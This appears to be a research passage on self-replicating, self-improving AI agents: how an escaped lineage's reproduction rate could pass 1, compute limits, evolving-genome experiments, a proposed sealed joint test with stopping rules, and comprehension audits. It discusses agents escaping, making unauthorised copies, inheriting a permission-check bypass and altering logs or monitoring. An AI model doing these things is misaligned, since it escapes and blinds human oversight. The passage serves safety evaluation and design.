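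The example assumes that each gain improves copying, that replicas inherit it, that there are enough targets, and that defenders do not improve. It also assumes that gains continue for long enough. If they instead halved each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, *R* would never rise above about 0.97, and the lineage would still die out. The same gains would take an agent that started at 0.85 past 1. How far *R* starts below 1 can therefore matter more than whether self-improvement ever becomes explosive.

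The example also assumes that improvement takes no time, but a replica that spends time improving itself has less time to copy itself before someone finds it. If improvement takes a tenth of each replica's life, *R* starts at 0.72 and passes 1 at the fourth step. If it takes half, *R* starts at 0.4 and doesn't pass 1 until the tenth step, by which time fewer than one lineage in 100 would still have members. Slow improvement therefore does little to help a lineage that defenders are actively removing.

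### Would an escaped system have enough computing power?

Training a better model takes far more computing power than running one. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that consequential recursive self-improvement depends on frontier models and large amounts of computing power and data. On this view, a system outside a laboratory could copy itself but not improve itself, and the example above would not apply. How convincing this is depends on what the system tries to improve.

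The argument is convincing for a successor trained from scratch. Hintze estimates that pre-training even Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest language models in common use, took on the order of 10²³ arithmetic operations. That is far beyond the budget of a hobbyist or small research group, and a frontier model needs much more.

The objection is weaker for further training of existing weights. The agents in PostTrainBench had ten hours on a single GPU, and some greatly improved a small model at one kind of task. A self-contained replica already has a GPU to run on, although training usually needs more memory than running. Broad improvement takes longer. GPT-6 Astra used 761 GPU-hours to turn a 30-billion-parameter base model into a good assistant. That would take about 32 days on one GPU, longer than the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion. Astra also started from an untuned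 model, which is easier to improve than one a company has already tuned carefully.

The objection is weakest for the harness. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) counts changes to prompts, tools, workflow or code as recursive self-design if later rounds can build on the versions kept. It does not require a system to rewrite its weights. Editing these files requires few resources, but finding out whether an edit helped can require many more. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) explores whether coding agents can choose which changes to keep by inspecting the code, without scoring each candidate on tasks.

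Copying also provides a crude test of each change, since replicas whose changes stop them from copying leave no descendants. This selection is wasteful and may be too slow when few replicas survive, but the lineage may need only a modest gain. Harness changes alone raised the Darwin Gödel Machine's score on coding problems from 20 to 50 percent, a relative gain well over the 25 percent in the example. That took 80 rounds, however, and nobody has measured how much harness changes improve copying.

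### Language models that evolved

Hintze's November 2026 study is the closest to an experiment in which replication and improvement happen together, but its models are tiny. In the main experiments, a model writes out a "genome", a text that serves both as a program and as training data, instead of copying its weights. When the program runs, it builds a new model with random weights and trains it to reproduce the same text. The new model then writes out its own version of the genome, and the cycle repeats. A surrounding program that Hintze calls "the box" draws the text from each model and runs the code, but doesn't determine what the offspring will be.

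Offspring vary because the box samples each character from the model's predicted probabilities, so a model that hasn't memorised the genome perfectly sometimes produces a wrong character. The simplest genome was 1,791 bytes long and built a model with about 1.2 million parameters. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation in the others was fatal because it broke the program. When Hintze added comments that the program ignored, harmless mutations appeared in the comments, and later generations inherited those mutations.

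To test selection, Hintze started a population of 100 with a deliberately poor replicator of about 27,000 parameters. Each model received the same computing budget *B*. Its own training cost *C* and each offspring cost *c*, so it could produce

*k* = (*B* − *C*) / *c*

offspring, rounded down. With a budget of 40 trillion operations, a training cost of 15.6 trillion and a cost of 1 trillion per offspring, the ancestor could produce 24. The box then drew 100 offspring at random from the whole pool to form the next generation. Models that copied themselves more accurately or more cheaply therefore left more descendants, although nobody scored them.

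Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 percent, and the average number of exact copies per model rose from about 1 to 20. Two mutations explain most of the change. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two settings at once. One made the model wider and the other made it learn faster. As in the example above, inherited changes raised the rate of reproduction, but here the box capped the population at 100. The experiment is weak evidence about capable agents, because these models could only copy themselves and Hintze had designed the genome so that small mutations could be useful.

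Selection also went wrong in an earlier run, where the box favoured models that trained quickly, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant that hardly trained took 99 of the 100 parent places, and its offspring couldn't reproduce, so the population died out in the next generation. A joint test should therefore count replicas that can themselves replicate, not just replicas that start.

In another lineage, the genome carried instructions for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Selection acted on the score, which rose from 0.475 to a perfect 1 in 107 steps, which took an hour and a quarter on one GPU. An ordinary program that mutated the same instructions without a language model improved about as fast. Traits that selection did not favour deteriorated. A lineage that carried 100 facts, but was not rewarded for knowing them, could answer 84 of the questions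 after 300 steps. Safety training might erode in the same way if selection neither rewards nor punishes it.

Hintze also tried passing on the weights directly, with random changes. These models had only 10,761 weights. Their average game score rose from 50 percent to at most 60, and most populations with the highest mutation rate died out. Twelve of those that survived began copying themselves exactly and stopped evolving, because a mutation had turned the line of code that altered the weights into a comment.

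The experiment with a real language model was less successful. A child of Qwen3-0.6B, trained for about two days on a rented GPU, copied the genome well but recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over chance on benchmarks. Producing 100 such children at higher quality would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Qwen3-0.6B also couldn't write a genome itself. Five of nine flagship models could, as could two open-weight models, the smaller with 27 billion parameters. So no model was both small enough to reproduce in this way with little compute and capable enough to write the genome it needed.

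Hintze concludes that large models are not on this evolutionary path. A large model might still copy its weights and train the copy further, but Hintze would call that "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution, because the lineage would pass on what it had learned. The study's list of modes omits an option that needs less compute, in which an agent copies its weights exactly and changes only its harness. Its offspring would keep all the parent's knowledge, and the changes would still be heritable.

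### What a joint test could look like

The design below combines parts of tests that different groups have run or proposed, but nobody has tried it as a whole.

Evaluators would set up an isolated network of machines, some with GPUs, and give an agent permission to copy itself and to change its harness or weights. They would run it under four conditions with the same total budget of computing power and time:

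| | The agent must stay the same | The agent may change itself |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Baseline | Improvement alone |
| Copies allowed | Exact copies | Both together |

After each round, evaluators would freeze the current version and measure how often it can copy itself and how well it improves other systems. If agents allowed to both copy and improve themselves improve faster than a single self-improving agent with the same budget, the copies are contributing useful work. If their later generations also copy themselves more often than exact copies do, improvement is helping replication.

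The budget has to be fixed, as it was for Srikanth and colleagues, and in a joint test it should cover both improvement and copying. An agent that spends half its budget on improvement would then have less left for copying, as it would outside the laboratory.

Evaluators should score an agent on tasks and target machines it has not seen, and measure its ability to improve separately from its ability to perform. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that the best current agent is not necessarily the one that produces the strongest descendants. Evaluators should also repeat the same safety tests on each generation. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that stores a way round a permission check as a reusable skill, which later versions inherit. They warn that finding the same fault in several descendants doesn't prove inheritance, because each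 may have learned it separately. Evaluators would need to record each replica's parent and what the replica received from it.

Evaluators would need to test at least six generations to see the turn in the table, and comparing neighbouring generations would waste runs. Suppose the first generation copies itself in 19 percent of attempts and each later generation's success rate is 1.1 times the previous one's. Evaluators would need about 7,000 attempts from each of the first two generations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Comparing the first generation with the one three generations later would take about 680 attempts from each, and with the one six generations later about 140 from each.

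Evaluators could keep the population from growing during the test by starting every generation with the same number of agents, counting the working replicas each produces, and deleting the surplus. This would be safer than letting the population grow unchecked, and it would prevent a lineage from dying out by chance before it had time to improve.

However, testing agents in small, separate groups would not show how they help each other. Cadotte simulated two lineages in which agents reproduced more when they met members of the other lineage. Each lineage began with 256 agents. A lineage on its own shrank to about eight agents in 12 generations and never grew in 32 runs. When the two lineages were run together, both grew in all 32 runs, to an average of nearly 20 times their starting size. A similar effect might arise if one version of an AI system were good at breaking into machines and another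 at fixing installation errors. Evaluators should therefore also run different versions together, with each version alone as a control.

A population of agents can become riskier even if no version changes, because riskier versions may leave more descendants. In another of Cadotte's examples, 90 percent of agents have a 1 percent chance of producing an unauthorised copy, while the other 10 percent have a 51 percent chance and leave twice as many descendants. The average risk rises from 6 percent to more than 16 percent in two generations, so a population that initially met a safety limit of 11 percent would no longer meet it.

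A joint test is riskier than a test of either ability, because success would leave evaluators with a better self-spreading agent than the one they started with. The network should have no route to the internet, including through shared services. Hintze's sandbox barred each model from using the network, starting other processes or reading another model's files, but a full agent needs more freedom than that, so the outer barrier matters more. Evaluators should begin with weaker models, agree on stopping rules beforehand and enforce them from machines that the agents can't reach. They should stop if:

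- an agent contacts anything outside the test network
- an agent alters its logs, its monitoring or the limits on the test
- nobody can trace a replica to its parent
- the estimate of *R* is clearly above 1, since the main question then has an answer
- the test reaches a preset number of generations or replicas

They should then delete the improved versions, and publish the measurements without the changes that produced them.

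As in any replication test, the measured *R* would depend on how well protected the test machines were. How fast *R* changes may be more useful. If *R* rises by 10% with each generation, an agent whose true *R* starts at 0.8 needs three generations to pass 1, while one that starts at 0.25 needs 15 and would almost certainly die out first.

### Comprehension audits between generations

A score doesn't measure whether people understand what a system has changed. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for AI companies, in which independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. For each important part of the design, code and research process, at least one of them must be able to say what it does and why the team chose it. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, which may be unknown.

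The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team has fixed the gap in its understanding. Repeated failures lead to stronger measures, such as withdrawing affected releases. The Beijing red line requires human approval before an AI system copies or improves itself, and Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval means little if the person giving it doesn't understand the work.

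They offer some evidence that understanding is declining. In open-source AI projects, the number of human review comments per line of code fell by more than half between early 2024 and mid-2026. The fall was steepest for changes with detectable AI use. Fewer comments don't prove less understanding, since people may discuss code elsewhere. Open-source projects may also differ from frontier laboratories. Nobody has yet piloted the audits.

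A joint test could require an audit before each new generation runs, in which a person must explain what the last generation changed and why its scores rose. This would work best for harness changes, which people can read. For further training, the audit could cover the data, method and results, but not what the new weights have learned.

Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits to detect a general loss of understanding from a sample. If a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of including at least one failure. If 5 percent would fail, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance. Sampling isn't enough here, because later generations can inherit a single bad change, so people would have to understand every change that the system keeps.

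The number of changes may be manageable, but their speed is a problem. Weco AI's system kept seven changes in eight days, and auditing all seven would take three and a half weeks at the pace planned for a pilot, about two audits a week. A company could accept that delay when building a new model. In a test, evaluators could run a few generations at a time inside the sealed network and audit before each new batch. No one can require these audits for an open-weight agent after its release, and Bodkin and colleagues exclude that case from their proposal.

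A change can pass an audit and still be unsafe. For example, people might be able to explain how an edit doubled the number of replicas that survive. The next generation should run only if people understand the changes and the results on unseen tasks are still within limits that evaluators set before the test began.
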